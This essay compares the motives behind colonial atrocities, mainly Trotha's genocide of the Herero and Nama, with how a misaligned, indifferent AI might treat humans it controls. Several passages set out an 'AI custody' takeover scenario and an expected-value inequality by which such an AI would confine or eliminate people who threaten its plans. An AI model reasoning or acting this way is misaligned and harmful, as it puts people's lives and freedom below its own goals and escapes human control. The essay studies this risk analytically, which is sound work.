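# Hatred, revenge and status-seeking in colonial atrocities, and whether an AI without them would be a less cruel custodian

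## The question and the motives it turns on

Governments, companies and settlers carried out colonial massacres and genocides to get land, labour and revenue. They also killed out of fear, revenge, and contempt for the people they ruled, and to gain standing among their own people. General Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German forces in South West Africa (now Namibia) in 1904, refused to let the Herero people surrender, although the colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted them alive as workers. The Namibian's *German general Von Throtha’s order for the Ovaherero extermination* reprints a passage in which Trotha noted that the governor saw the Herero as "necessary labour material", and wrote that he himself wanted to annihilate the nation or, failing that, to expel it.

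Most arguments about the risk from artificial intelligence concern an agent with no feelings about people. It would harm them only because they were in its way or because it had another use for what they need to live. If hatred, revenge and status-seeking caused most of the cruelty of colonial rule, life under such an agent might be much milder than life under Trotha. But if self-interest and disregard caused most of it, removing the other motives would change little.

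### Misaligned AI and AI custody

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it over a very large number of examples until its behaviour scores well. The system's aims come from that process, and developers do not write them out line by line. A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and those aims need not be malicious. A system meant to make useful things for a company would be misaligned if it came to pursue high sales figures by any means instead, and so would a system that wanted people to suffer.

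AI custody here means a situation in which people survive but an AI with its own aims controls the conditions of their lives, including what they eat, where they may go and whether they are treated when they fall ill. Some writers on AI risk don't expect this situation, because they think a far more capable and indifferent AI would kill everyone, either for resources or to stop people from building a rival. If that argument fails, custody remains possible. Colonial history is most relevant to this case, because colonial administrations also controlled people whose welfare was not the purpose of the colony.

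The comparison depends on the difference between indifference and hostility. An indifferent agent does not care what happens to someone, good or bad. Any harm it does is instrumental, either a means to something else or a by-product of getting it. A hostile agent wants the victim to suffer, submit or disappear, even if it gains nothing further.

### The motives, and two psychologists' lists

Six motives recur in writing on colonial violence. Material interest is the gain in land, labour, goods, revenue or security that someone expects from an act. Fear is the expectation of harm from others and the emotion that usually goes with it. Revenge is harm done because of a past injury, whether or not it prevents a future one. Deterrence is harm done or threatened to prevent future acts. It is easily confused with revenge, but a calm person can practise it. Racial contempt is the belief that a people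 ranks so low that its suffering counts for little or nothing. Status-seeking is acting to gain or keep standing among superiors, rivals or subjects.

Sadism is harder to identify, because much behaviour looks sadistic but isn't. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some circumstances. Bullfighting is a doubtful case, because the crowd may merely lack empathy for the bull and enjoy an impressive spectacle. One test is whether people will make an effort to be cruel. Herbert, in *Everyday Sadism*, describes research in which people with various dark personality traits all hurt an innocent opponent when it was easy, but only the sadists spent time and effort for the chance to do it. (Accepting a loss to make someone else worse off, with no gain to oneself, is spite.) Buhler's definition also counts some revenge as sadism,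 since it includes people who want a victim to suffer because they think the victim deserves it. It seems better to keep the two separate here, because an avenger may at some point decide that the victim has suffered enough.

Psychologists have drawn up lists of their own. Baumeister and Vohs (2004), in *Four Roots of Evil*, trace evil acts to instrumentality (harm as a means to money, power or some other end), threatened egotism, idealism and sadism. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *Relation of Threatened Egotism to Violence and Aggression*, reviewed evidence on aggression and crime and rejected the common view that low self-esteem is an important cause of violence. They found that violence most often came from people who thought very highly of themselves and met someone or something that disputed that opinion. Steven Pinker counts five "inner demons": practical violence, dominance,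 revenge, sadism and ideology.

The table compares the six motives with these lists and adds idealism, which is in both lists and matters more for AI than one might expect. An "indifferent agent" is one that does not value people's welfare for its own sake.

| Motive | What the perpetrator is after | Nearest of Baumeister and Vohs's roots | Nearest of Pinker's demons | Could an indifferent agent have it? |
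|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material interest | Land, labour, goods, revenue, security | Instrumentality | Practical violence | Yes |
| Fear | Safety from an expected attack | None | None | It could judge something a threat, without the emotion |
| Revenge | Harm to someone who did harm | Threatened egotism, in part | Revenge | No, though it could punish to deter |
| Racial contempt | Nothing in itself; the victim hardly counts | None | None | It could share the disregard, without the ranking of peoples |
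| Status-seeking | Standing in the eyes of others | Threatened egotism | Dominance | Only as a means |
| Sadism | The suffering itself | Sadism | Sadism | No |
| Idealism | A perfected world or a sacred goal | Idealism | Ideology | It could have the overriding goal, without the wish to punish unbelievers |

### What an agent without hostility could still do

Practical violence hardly needs a special psychology. Teaching a class recorded in Edge's *A History of Violence* (2011), Pinker describes exploitation as going after something one wants "where a living thing happens to be in the way". On his account, it only requires the usual inhibitions to drop to zero. People who worry about AI describe a misaligned system in similar terms.

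The hopeful view leaves out the fact that people have restraints as well as hostile motives. Pinker's list of these restraints includes empathy, self-control and the moral sense. Baumeister, in *Human Evil*, hopes stronger restraints will reduce violence, since he thinks its root causes will not go away any time soon. An agent that gave people's welfare no weight would neither hate them nor sympathize with them. The right comparison is therefore between a colonial official and an agent that lacks both his malice and his scruples, and we cannot tell from the definitions alone which loss matters more.

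Idealism can be divided in a similar way. Pinker identifies two ideas that make ideology violent. The first is that if a utopia would be infinitely good for infinitely long, its benefits outweigh any amount of violence used to reach it. The second is that people who hear of the utopia and oppose it must be arbitrarily evil, so they deserve arbitrarily severe punishment. An indifferent AI would have no use for the idea that people deserve punishment. But an AI that put enormous value on some goal could make the same sort of calculation as a zealot, without the zealot's passion, if it gave little or no weight to what people lost along the way.

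Fear is the motive most likely to mislead, because the emotion is only part of what makes frightened people dangerous. A machine that feels no fear could still have a frightened person's reason to attack first. Pinker (2011) makes this point in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* with what he calls the Pacifist's Dilemma. It is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two parties gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. In Pinker's version, each side can profit by attacking a peaceful neighbour, and each badly wants to avoid being the peaceful neighbour when the other attacks. Two sides that would both prefer peace may then go to war, and this reasoning does not depend on how either side feels.

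The same reasoning can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that people will damage the AI's plans, *D* how much it would lose if they did, and *c* how much it would use up in making them harmless. If that would remove the danger entirely, a purely calculating agent acts when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*. An emotional enemy tends to get *p* wrong. Pinker says that people exaggerate their adversaries' malevolence, so a calm and accurate agent ought to spare some harmless people whom a frightened garrison would have shot. But a very capable agent may also have a very low *c*. If *D* is a million units and *c* is ten, it has reason to act whenever *p* is above one in a hundred thousand. It might confine people rather than kill them if confinement had the lower *c*, which is one way custody might come about.

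Pinker's five demons don't include fear, but that may be because of how he sorted them. In a paper on the decline of war, he recalls an earlier list of his that included greed, fear, revenge, rage, tribalism and self-deception.

Status can be useful too. Scientific American's *Violent Pride* points out that in some settings a person who loses face may be killed, because respect is what keeps others from attacking him. An AI without pride might likewise guard a reputation for carrying out its threats, but it should be unmoved by an insult that didn't affect anyone's behaviour. Similarly, an AI indifferent to revenge would punish people only where punishment changed what people did later. Whether real AI systems would be indifferent in this sense is a separate question. Buhler suggests that a built-in desire to punish wrongdoers helped human ancestors avoid exploitation, and he took up the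 subject partly to learn whether a similar desire could evolve in advanced AI.

### Contempt without hatred

Writers often conflate contempt and hatred, and colonial officials certainly could feel both, but the two differ in the weight, *w*, that one party gives to another's welfare. If someone cares about you, *w* is above zero, and he is worse off when you suffer. If he hates you, *w* is below zero, so he wants you to suffer and may make sacrifices to bring it about. If an official feels contempt for you, *w* is at or near zero. He may do nothing to you, but he may also fail to send food because the matter didn't seem important.

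In the Edge class, Pinker also distinguishes dehumanising people, or seeing them as less than human, from demonising them, or seeing them as fully human and evil by choice. He credits the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen with sorting genocides by whether the killers dehumanised their victims, demonised them or did both. Demonising belongs with hatred and revenge because it needs someone to blame. Dehumanising is closer to contempt, but it can lead to more than neglect. Pinker notes that colonists described Native Americans as vermin, and people kill vermin on purpose because vermin do damage. In a case like that, people kill out of fear or self-interest, and contempt removes the objection to killing.

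An indifferent AI's *w* would also be zero. It would hold no theory of race and take no pleasure in anyone's humiliation, but it could treat people much as an official who thought them beneath notice did. The AI could be worse in one respect, because its indifference could extend to everybody, while the official cared about his own family and countrymen, some of whom might object to what he did.

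Pinker gives an example from farming of how much harm can come from a *w* of zero. Asked whether people had turned their violence on animals, he said that callousness towards animals had stayed roughly constant while industrial efficiency had grown. People also switched from beef to poultry, partly for their health, and about 200 chickens supply as much meat as one cow. The number of animals killed rose steeply, although on his account people had become no crueller.

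Neglect of this kind largely falls outside the motives listed above. In *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker uses the dictionary definition of violence, physical force meant to cause damage or injury, which he says includes deliberate famines. A famine that officials merely allowed to continue is a different case. His demons explain attacks, but one should not expect them to explain neglect, such as a camp having no doctor.

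### Three questions for each kind of evidence

The presence of a hostile motive does not show that it caused anything. People usually act from several motives at once, as Fiske and Rai (2014), in *The prevailing wisdom*, stress; their own theory is that most violence has a moral motive, but they allow for others pulling alongside or against it. A commander may loathe the people he kills and yet kill exactly as many as a bored accountant in his place would have done. What one wants to know is the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that the same interests would have produced without the hostility. Nobody can observe the second quantity. Three questions help to estimate it:

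- Did the violence serve the material interest of those who ordered it?
- Did it continue after it had stopped paying?
- Did people with the same interests but other feelings act differently?

Whether violence was beneficial depends here on whether it benefited those who ordered it. A massacre that ruined a colony's economy could still have made a settler's fortune or an officer's career. People also misjudge their interests, so a killing that harmed those who ordered it may show only that they made a mistake. Even where they did benefit, that doesn't establish their motive, because they may have wanted to do it anyway.

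Violence that continues after the land is taken and resistance has ended looks more like hatred. But it can also be meant to deter other groups, or be routine, as when officials are still carrying out the previous year's orders. The evidence of hatred is much stronger when the person in charge knew there was nothing left to gain and said so.

The nearest thing to an experiment is a comparison between people who shared interests but differed in feeling. Leutwein and Trotha are the obvious pair because they served the same emperor in the same colony, but they differed in more than temperament. Leutwein, as governor, was responsible for the colony's economy, while Trotha, as a general, was expected to win a war. Some of what looks like hatred in Trotha may have come from his role, and other pairs raise the same difficulty.

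### Three measures of a custodian's cruelty

Death tolls can mislead badly when the subject is custody, though they are the figures historians argue over most and the easiest to compare across cases. A custodian that needs its captives alive has a reason to keep deaths down, but that need alone gives it no reason to care about anything else. Leutwein's policy would have kept more Herero alive, but as labourers for the people who had taken their land.

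So one also has to ask how much the living suffer, and whether it ends. When someone in the Edge class suggested that slavery was on the rise again, Pinker replied that modern trafficking could not be compared with African slavery in its death rate, the suffering it inflicted or how much of a person's life it took up. This report uses nearly the same measures, but extends the last one beyond a single life because custody can pass to the captives' children.

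Baumeister finds that, for the victim, the sadist is the worst perpetrator to face, because the victim's suffering is itself what he wants. Idealists are hard to bargain with, because many of them believe that their goal requires the victim's death. A man whose pride is hurt may stop once he feels satisfied, and someone who only wants money will often take it and leave. But the robber leaves because his victim can hand over what he came for. People in AI custody could get better treatment only by offering something that the AI wanted and could not get more easily without them, so an indifferent AI might not be one of the better captors, as this ranking would suggest it is.

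## Letters, diaries and orders from the war on the Herero and Nama

Trotha wrote a good deal about his reasons for what he did. He reported to Berlin, quarrelled with Leutwein by letter and kept diaries, five of which survive from 1904 and 1905. The diaries stayed in private hands for decades, and few researchers had seen them when Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2022) announced that two of its historians, Andreas Eckl and Matthias Häussler, were preparing an edition. It came out in 2024. Other Germans in the colony objected in writing to what Trotha was doing, so we can also ask whether people facing the same war wanted what he wanted.

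### From land loss to the Waterberg

Much of the conflict between the Germans and the Herero was about land. *Land Dispossession and Resilience 1906-1914* (Werner, 2024) describes how the Herero lost it. In the late 1890s rinderpest, a cattle plague, killed an estimated 95 per cent of their cattle, while settlers saved between half and 95 per cent of their own by inoculating them. The Herero had paid traders in livestock and now had little but land to pay with, so their paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, began to sell it on a large scale. By 1904 settlers had acquired about 3.7 million hectares, and the colonial state and the land companies claimed another 39 million in Herero and Nama country. Together, these areas made up more than four-fifths of the area the Germans later policed. Many Herero still lived on land that the Germans claimed only on paper, but Paul Rohrbach, the colony's settlement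 commissioner, thought the more far-sighted among them could foresee losing it.

Settlers also cheated, raped and killed Africans. Leutwein told Trotha in June 1904 that "murder and manslaughter" had been a daily occurrence before the war and a Sunday entertainment for the settlers. *Race Warrior?* (Häussler, 2024) quotes Trotha's diary entry on the conversation. Trotha found the story plausible, but he had no interest in causes and wanted a "remorseless war against the mob".

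The Herero attacked on 12 January 1904. Within days they held the whole centre of the colony except for the military bases, and they killed 123 Germans, according to *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century* (Zimmerer, 2024). Their leaders had ordered them to spare women, children and missionaries, and they did so almost without exception. But rumours spread among the Germans that the Herero had murdered and mutilated hundreds of people, including women and children. *The Herero and Nama War in German South West Africa* (Dedering, 2024) shows that one of the colony's two settler newspapers listed German casualties by name as dead, seriously wounded or slightly wounded, and often exaggerated African atrocities. In February a missionary wrote that people everywhere were talking of shooting the Herero down to the last man. Settlers and soldiers did carry out massacres, which drove Herero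 who had stayed out of the war to take up arms.

Leutwein, who governed the colony and commanded its troops, warned Berlin on 23 February against those who wanted the Herero annihilated. He wrote that sixty or seventy thousand people could not be exterminated "just like that", and that the colony needed them as labourers and small cattle breeders. But he also wanted the Herero, including those who had not fought, to be "politically dead", disarmed, and confined to reserves just large enough for their needs.

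This was too mild for Berlin. The German press was outraged to learn that Leutwein had been in touch with Samuel Maharero, and his superiors forbade him to open talks without the Kaiser's approval. In May Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the command to Trotha, over the objections of the chancellor, the war minister, the chief of the General Staff and the Colonial Department. Leutwein kept only the title of governor. Trotha's first order, issued while he was still at sea, allowed officers to have armed rebels shot without trial but threatened severe punishment for soldiers who punished Africans on their own initiative. Zimmerer thinks Trotha was putting the killing under central control.

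By August a large part of the Herero nation had gathered at the Waterberg with their families and cattle, apparently expecting the kind of peace offer that Leutwein used to make. Trotha planned to surround them, win one decisive battle and force them to surrender, and the Germans had built camps for 8,000 prisoners. They attacked on 11 August. Most of the Herero broke through the German line and fled into the Omaheke, a largely waterless region in the east of the colony. Kreienbaum (2024), in *The Herero War and the Question of Genocide*, reports that most recent historians see this escape as the failure of Trotha's plan. Horst Drechsler, who first described the war as genocide in 1966, thought Trotha had intended the escape.

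German units pursued the Herero for seven weeks, until the soldiers could go no further. A captain at headquarters recalled hearing shots in the thorn bushes whenever patrols found stragglers. The General Staff's official history described sick and helpless people lying parched in the bush, and added in a satisfied tone that the Omaheke desert would finish what German arms had begun.

Trotha's proclamation is dated 2 October in the printed text, but Häussler dates it to 3 October. In the English version published by German History in Documents and Images, *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, he told the Herero that they were no longer German subjects and had to leave the country. His men would shoot any Herero they found inside the border, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle". They would drive women and children back or fire on them. In a note for the troops,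 Trotha explained that they were to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run. He expected the soldiers to take no more male prisoners, but also to commit no atrocities against women and children. The only place to run was the Omaheke, where thousands died of thirst.

The policy lasted about two months. On 23 November Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, wrote to the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that one could approve of Trotha's intentions but that Trotha lacked the power to carry them out. Typhus and malaria were weakening the troops, small groups of Herero kept getting through the cordon, and many of the Nama in the south had joined the war in October. Officials in Berlin also feared that other countries would use the proclamation as propaganda. The Kaiser withdrew it in December, and Bülow told Trotha to put the surviving Herero in concentration camps,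 where a great many more died.

Estimates of the Herero dead range from just over 10,000 to 100,000, because there are no reliable figures for the Herero population before the war or for the number of survivors. Zimmerer puts the population before the war at 70,000 to 80,000, and Werner gives about 80,000, of whom 20,000 survived. If either is roughly right, 100,000 deaths would be impossible. Survivors were hard to count because some escaped to British territory and others hid in the bush, out of reach of police patrols. Werner's figures imply about 60,000 deaths over the whole war. They do not separate those who died of thirst in 1904 from those who died later as prisoners, so we can't use them to work out how many people died because of Trotha's decision.

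### What Trotha wrote and what he left out

Trotha wrote the diary entries that bear most directly on motive before he had fought a major battle against the Herero, and so before he had lost his chance of a quick victory. The historian Joachim Zeller quotes three of them in *Trotha’s Diary Records Genocidal Intent*, a review of the diary in The Namibian. On 1 July 1904 Trotha wrote that the natives must be destroyed and added "see America". On 16 July he wrote that bringing peace by any means other than "rivers of blood" would be wrong, and on 3 August that the purpose of the whole war was "destruction of the whole nation".

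Trotha also passed up a chance to try to split the Herero before the battle. On 13 July Major Ludwig von Estorff, a career officer who had served in the colony before the war, telegraphed that according to prisoners one Herero chief, Salatiel Kambazembi, no longer wanted to fight. Trotha wrote that this would do Salatiel no good, using a German saying that means people caught together hang together. A commander who only wanted to win with as little fighting as possible would at least have found out what Salatiel was offering.

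The letters are more argumentative, because Trotha wrote them to justify himself. In his report to Schlieffen on 4 October, he called the rising the "beginning of a race war" and claimed that his precise knowledge of many African tribes had taught him that Africans gave way only to "raw force" and never to treaties. On 27 October he wrote to Leutwein that he had driven the Herero into a region where they could no longer exist. On 5 November he told Leutwein that his policy was to use force "with blatant terrorism, and even with cruelty", and that he would annihilate rebellious tribes with "streams of blood and streams of money".

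Trotha's stated reason, that Africans yield only to force, doesn't explain why he refused to accept the Herero's surrender once force had been used. He may have been making an example of them to other peoples, and in April 1905 he did threaten the Nama with the same fate. But earlier threats had helped bring the Nama into the war. Hendrik Witbooi, their most influential leader, had supplied the Germans with fighters against the Herero. Nineteen of these fighters deserted in August 1904 and came home reporting that German soldiers said the Nama would be next, and Witbooi then declared war on the Germans.

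These papers are limited evidence of what Trotha felt. *Vernichten*, the German verb for "annihilate" or "destroy", could mean breaking an enemy's ability to resist, and some historians read him that way. That reading is hard to believe for October, because by then, as Kreienbaum points out, he was having all the men shot and women and children chased back into the desert. The July and August entries are more ambiguous, because Leutwein also wanted the Herero finished as a political body, and Trotha would not have needed camps for 8,000 prisoners if he had planned to kill everybody.

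The diary also has large gaps. Häussler calls it "astonishing what he didn't write down" (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2022). Trotha mostly noted what was out of the ordinary, such as an argument or a special meal. Zeller found no empathy for the dying in the diary and no description of their suffering, but he was surprised to find no evidence of extreme racism either. Trotha's photograph album of the war contains no pictures of bodies or of the enemy. Eckl (2024) argues in *A Visual Narrative of Genocide?* that Trotha compiled it to answer his critics by making the campaign look like an ordinary war.

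Trotha wanted the Herero gone, but the published extracts from his diary do not show him enjoying their suffering, so he does not look much like a sadist. He seems to have paid their suffering very little attention, though too much of the diary is left out to be sure. Despite his hostility, he could be as indifferent to how they died as someone who had never hated them.

### Estorff's objection

Leutwein raised his economic objection before the battle of the Waterberg. Zimmerer recounts that when Trotha arrived in Windhoek, Leutwein urged him to negotiate because the colony would need Herero labour. Trotha replied that South West Africa was meant for white settlers, who could do the work themselves. But their different jobs might explain the disagreement.

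Estorff is a better comparison, since he had no colony to run. He led one of the units that followed the Herero into the Omaheke, so he faced the same enemy as Trotha and the same lack of water. In his memoirs he described following their tracks from well to well and finding heaps of cattle that had died of thirst. Zimmerer believes he wrote "cattle" where he meant people. Estorff thought the Herero had been "punished enough" and proposed taking them back, but Trotha "wanted them completely exterminated". Estorff considered the policy "as foolish as it was cruel".

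Trotha's diary supports the story in Estorff's memoir, which is useful because memoirs often flatter their writers. On 23 September Trotha noted that Estorff wanted to negotiate, then wrote: "Everything will be shot dead! – Basta!" His explanation for Estorff's plea was that Estorff wanted to become governor.

Estorff objected only to continuing after the Herero had, in his judgement, been punished enough, and he thought that both people and cattle could still be saved. A professional soldier in the same desert as Trotha saw that the killing was no longer useful, and he told his commander so at the time. This is strong evidence that the situation alone did not force Trotha to continue, though Estorff's years in the colony may have given him attachments that Trotha, a newcomer, lacked.

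### Shame, doctrine, race and rivalry

In a book published in German in 2018, Häussler argued that Trotha set out to win a crushing victory and turned to extermination only when his plans failed. Grawe (2023), in *The Herero Genocide*, a review of the English translation, finds this convincing and says Trotha moved from shame to anger and finally to hatred. He was ashamed because people he thought inferior had escaped him, and he could neither catch them nor admit defeat. According to Kreienbaum, Häussler thinks that even the proclamation was meant mainly to frighten the Herero out of the colony. On this account, the campaign became genocide later in October, when Trotha could see that most of them would neither reach British territory nor survive in the desert, but did not change course.

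This explains the timing well. Trotha prepared for prisoners in August, suffered an embarrassing failure, and then refused to take any in October. It also fits the behaviour of ordinary soldiers, whose fear, bitterness and frustration led them to kill without orders from above. But the entries of July and August are hard to reconcile with it. If Trotha already wanted the whole nation destroyed before the battle, shame cannot have given him the idea. It could still have made him act on it literally, or kept him going when others wanted to stop. Grawe, who accepts the sequence, also credits Häussler with using psychological research to explain people's behaviour, so the account depends partly on a general theory of how shame works.

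Isabel Hull, a historian at Cornell, gives emotion a much smaller part in explaining the same events. According to Kreienbaum's summary of her argument, German military doctrine aimed at total victory in a decisive battle. When the Waterberg did not bring one, pursuit was the logical next step. Trotha still forbade his soldiers to kill women and children. In mid-September the pursuers ran short of food and water, and he ordered them to drive women and children away from the waterholes as well. Hull argues that the war became genocide at this point. The October proclamation then made what the troops were already doing official policy.

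If Hull is right, an organisation can exterminate people because it pursues a goal with no stopping point short of complete success, and its commander's feelings hardly matter. An AI that pursued such a goal would pose the same danger. Schlieffen's letter is good evidence for her view. He was in Berlin, far from the humiliation in the desert, and as a professional he still approved of the aim and objected only that it could not be done. Susanne Kuß, another historian Kreienbaum discusses, adds that troops short of supplies had a practical motive, because they saw prisoners as competitors for food.

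There are two main objections to Hull. The first is that Estorff was a career officer like Trotha but disagreed with him, so doctrine cannot have dictated the result. The second concerns Hull's claim that Germany's army went to such extremes because civilians could not restrain it. The chancellor, a civilian, got the proclamation withdrawn, which Kreienbaum thinks is hard to reconcile with her thesis. This objection seems weaker than he makes it, because the order to withdraw the proclamation came two months after it was issued, when thousands of people were already dead.

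Zimmerer argues that Hull leaves out ideology. He thinks Trotha was obsessed with a coming race war and knew before he landed that it would end with the destruction of the Herero, even if he hadn't settled the tactics. On this account, military setbacks gave Trotha the opportunity. Zimmerer bases his argument partly on the conversation about labour in Windhoek, which took place before the battle, and the diary entries of July and August now support him too.

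Häussler shows that some of the case against Trotha is circular. Drechsler wrote that Trotha was already known for ruthless methods in East Africa and China, and cited a colonial encyclopaedia whose entry on him does not mention any. Later writers repeated the claim. Trotha's brutality towards the Herero made it seem likely, and the claim then helped to explain that brutality. Häussler also finds that Trotha did not otherwise use the phrase "race war" or explain it.

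Contempt for Africans was also very common among the Germans who wanted the Herero alive. Leutwein shared enough of it to plan the end of the Herero as a people with their own institutions, and many settlers wanted them as low-paid workers. So racial contempt alone does not distinguish the Germans who wanted to exterminate the Herero from those who wanted to use them. It may better explain why appeals to the Herero's suffering had so little effect. According to Zimmerer, humanitarian concern was not among Berlin's reasons for withdrawing the proclamation.

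The remaining explanation is about standing among colleagues. Steinmetz (2008), in *The Colonial State as a Social Field*, argues that colonial officials competed for "ethnographic capital", the prestige they granted one another for a supposed gift for judging the character and culture of the colonised. An official needed no training in ethnology to have it, but other Germans had to believe that he understood "the natives". The competition was also between social classes. Trotha came from an old noble family, and Leutwein was the university-educated son of a Lutheran minister. Officials from the educated middle class tended to claim insight into foreign minds, whereas noble officers tended to judge peoples as enemies and present themselves as experts in force.

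Steinmetz thinks the quarrel made Trotha more extreme. Part of his evidence is that Trotha boasted of terrorism and rivers of blood in a letter to Leutwein, not in public. Trotha's remark about Estorff also supports this view, since it shows that he took even a plea for mercy for a bid for office. But Trotha wrote the boast on 5 November, a month after the proclamation, so he might only have been defending a decision he had made for other reasons. Steinmetz himself says it is impossible to know whether Trotha would have gone as far as genocide without a middle-class rival.

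### The same commander and the Nama

Häussler's more recent essay compares Trotha's treatment of the Herero and the Nama. Trotha fought the Nama for most of his time in the colony and repeatedly tried to make peace with them. In his proclamation of 22 April 1905, he offered to spare the lives of those who surrendered, except for people who had murdered whites or ordered such murders at the start of the rising. He threatened those who fought on with the fate of the Herero.

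Besides issuing proclamations, Trotha tried to negotiate. After an indecisive fight in March 1905, he asked a Catholic priest to go to Jacob Marenke, one of the ablest commanders in the south, and promise him dignified and generous treatment if he surrendered. Marenke disliked the conditions, and Trotha then agreed to let Marenke's people keep their remaining cattle, but a German raid had already broken up the talks. Trotha sent his nephew, Thilo, with a letter to another leader, Cornelius Fredericks. A German patrol interrupted that meeting, and Thilo died in the fighting that followed. Trotha also arranged for a missionary to speak with the Witbooi, but the party found no one to talk to.

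Trotha negotiated with the Nama, although most theories of his motives suggest he should have been harsher with them than with the Herero. Germans in the colony generally disliked the Nama even more. They valued the Herero for their labour, while one settler described the Nama as an "unnecessary burden" in peacetime. Friedrich von Lindequist, who later became governor, considered the Nama the most reprehensible of the rebels because they had deserted an ally. Contempt and the Nama's low value as workers would both have given Trotha reason to be harsher, and the new risings could have confirmed his prediction of a race war. That he negotiated anyway suggests that his racism did not by itself commit him to extermination.

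Häussler thinks the Kaiser probably made the difference. Wilhelm had personally picked Trotha to defeat the Herero, and Trotha recalled being told to put down the rising "with all means". He took this to rule out negotiation, and told Schlieffen that he did not feel authorised to start talks unless the Kaiser explicitly directed it. He asked more than once whether the Kaiser approved of his methods and got no answer, which he read as consent. The war in the south began months after he arrived, so he could not have brought instructions about it. There he did what seemed practical.

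On this account, the motive was a wish to satisfy a superior, which does not require hatred of the victims. The account also spreads the responsibility. Gewald (2004), in *Imperial Germany and the Herero of Southern Africa*, likewise concludes that the atrocities were officially sanctioned.

The comparison has weaknesses, however. Nobody recorded what the Kaiser said to Trotha, and Trotha described it at a time when he needed someone to share the blame. Also, if Trotha had only been carrying out the Kaiser's wishes, the Kaiser's December order should have changed his mind. He did pass the order on, but he called it a "supreme act of mercy for the mob", said that his own position was unchanged and asked for a new governor to be sent at once, because "I don't negotiate with the mob". He may have reacted out of wounded pride, since he felt that the Kaiser had abandoned him, but he still sounds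 like a man with his own grudge against the Herero.

The timing is a further difficulty, because the attempts at peace that Häussler describes all date from March 1905 or later. By then Berlin had rejected the policy of taking no prisoners, the German public was losing patience, and Trotha was tired of the war. He may simply have learned that annihilation was beyond his means. Zimmerer writes that the Germans used a strategy of annihilation against the Nama as they had against the Herero, occupying waterholes and at least accepting the deaths of women and children. Häussler disagrees, because he thinks similar measures meant something different when the enemy could still surrender. He accepts that the Nama suffered genocide, but thinks it came more through deportation, internment and "native policy" than through Trotha's campaigns. By Werner's figures, the Nama numbered between 17,000 and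 31,000 before the war, and the 1911 census counted 9,781.

Trotha's reputation also made peace harder once he wanted it. In a letter of May 1905, Marenke repeatedly wrote that he was afraid, and accused Trotha of talking about peace while Germans shot his envoys. After the proclamation to the Herero, Marenke had little reason to trust a German promise of mercy.

### Land, cattle and the shortage of workers

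The desire for property might explain the whole war. In May 1905 the Colonial Department asked officials in Windhoek how to confiscate what the Africans owned. Hans Tecklenburg, the deputy governor, replied that missing the chance would be a sign of weakness. He wanted to take the land and forbid people to own livestock, since they would have nowhere to graze it. The Kaiser signed an order on 26 December 1905 expropriating all the property of the Herero, and in August 1906 their land became Crown land. A similar order against the Nama took effect in September 1907. The motives were quite open. Settlers wanted compensation for their losses, and the Herero had been competitors who could raise cattle more cheaply.

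The killing did little to help with any of this. Much of the wealth of the Herero was in cattle, and Trotha's pursuit drove the herds into a desert where most of them died. Soldiers ate some of the surviving cattle, and settlers received some of the rest. The settlers also needed workers to rebuild their farms, but the army had killed or driven out most of the people who might have done the work. Steinmetz writes that the labour shortage lasted for years. Leutwein regarded cattle, African labour and mining as the pillars of the colony's economy. He later complained bitterly that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy all the cattle and two-thirds of the African workforce.

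In February 1904 Leutwein showed how Germany could get the land without extermination. He would have disarmed the Herero, broken up their political institutions and moved them to small reserves. His plan required the Germans to defeat the Herero, but not to keep them from surrendering. The material motive therefore explains the conquest and the confiscations much better than it explains the proclamation. Dead people cannot reclaim their land, and a settler who wanted a farm might have gained from the war even while the colony as a whole lost by it. But Trotha owned no farm in the colony, as far as his papers show, and he knew the economic argument well enough to reject it twice, in Windhoek before the battle and again in his report of 4 October.

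After Trotha gave up his command in November 1905, Lindequist's administration treated the survivors in ways that served the settlers' interests far more closely. Missionaries gathered some 12,500 Herero from the bush, many of them emaciated, and handed them over to the prison camps. New regulations in 1906 and 1907 required Africans to carry passes and to get a permit before leaving their district. They could not acquire land without the governor's permission, which no governor gave under German rule. To prevent people from gathering and organising, the regulations normally allowed no more than ten African families or individual workers to live on one plot. Africans without a labour contract had no legal rights, and officials could punish them as vagrants.

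Leutwein had wanted to leave the Herero small reserves, but Tecklenburg and Lindequist refused them even that. In most other respects, the survivors lived as Leutwein had intended in February 1904, "politically dead" and working for the people who had taken their land. If his view had prevailed, many more Herero would probably have survived the war, but they would have lived much as the actual survivors did.

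## Official inquiries and company records: killing to punish and killing for profit

Trotha explained his motives in letters and a diary. Few of the men who ordered colonial killings wrote so candidly, and often the best evidence of their motives is what they later told an official inquiry. Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer, whose soldiers shot hundreds of people in the Indian city of Amritsar in 1919, told an inquiry that he had wanted to punish them. The Dutch East India Company wanted nutmeg from the Banda Islands, and companies in the Congo and the Putumayo wanted rubber. If hatred and revenge cause most colonial cruelty, the companies should have been less cruel than Dyer.

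### The shooting at Amritsar

The government of India appointed the Disorders Inquiry Committee (1920), led by the Scottish judge Lord Hunter, to look into unrest in the Punjab and elsewhere. Its five British members signed one report and its three Indian members signed another, but the two groups agreed on most of the facts.

The violence in Amritsar began on 10 April 1919, when the Punjab government deported two local leaders of the campaign against the Rowlatt Act, a new law that gave officials wide emergency powers. Angry crowds tried to reach the deputy commissioner's house, and soldiers fired on them. Rioters murdered five Europeans and set fire to the town hall and a bank. They also beat a missionary, Miss Sherwood, and left her for dead in a narrow street. Some Hindus picked her up and got her medical help. Troops killed about ten people that day.

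Dyer took command on the evening of the 11th. The next day a crowd at one of the city gates was slow to disperse, and he considered opening fire but decided he ought to warn people first. On the morning of the 13th he went round the city with an official who read out a ban on processions and gatherings and threatened to break them up by force of arms. They missed large parts of the city. The Indian members estimated that 8,000 to 10,000 people could have heard the order, in a city of at least 160,000. The police officer guiding the party said he had taken the shortest way out because of the heat.

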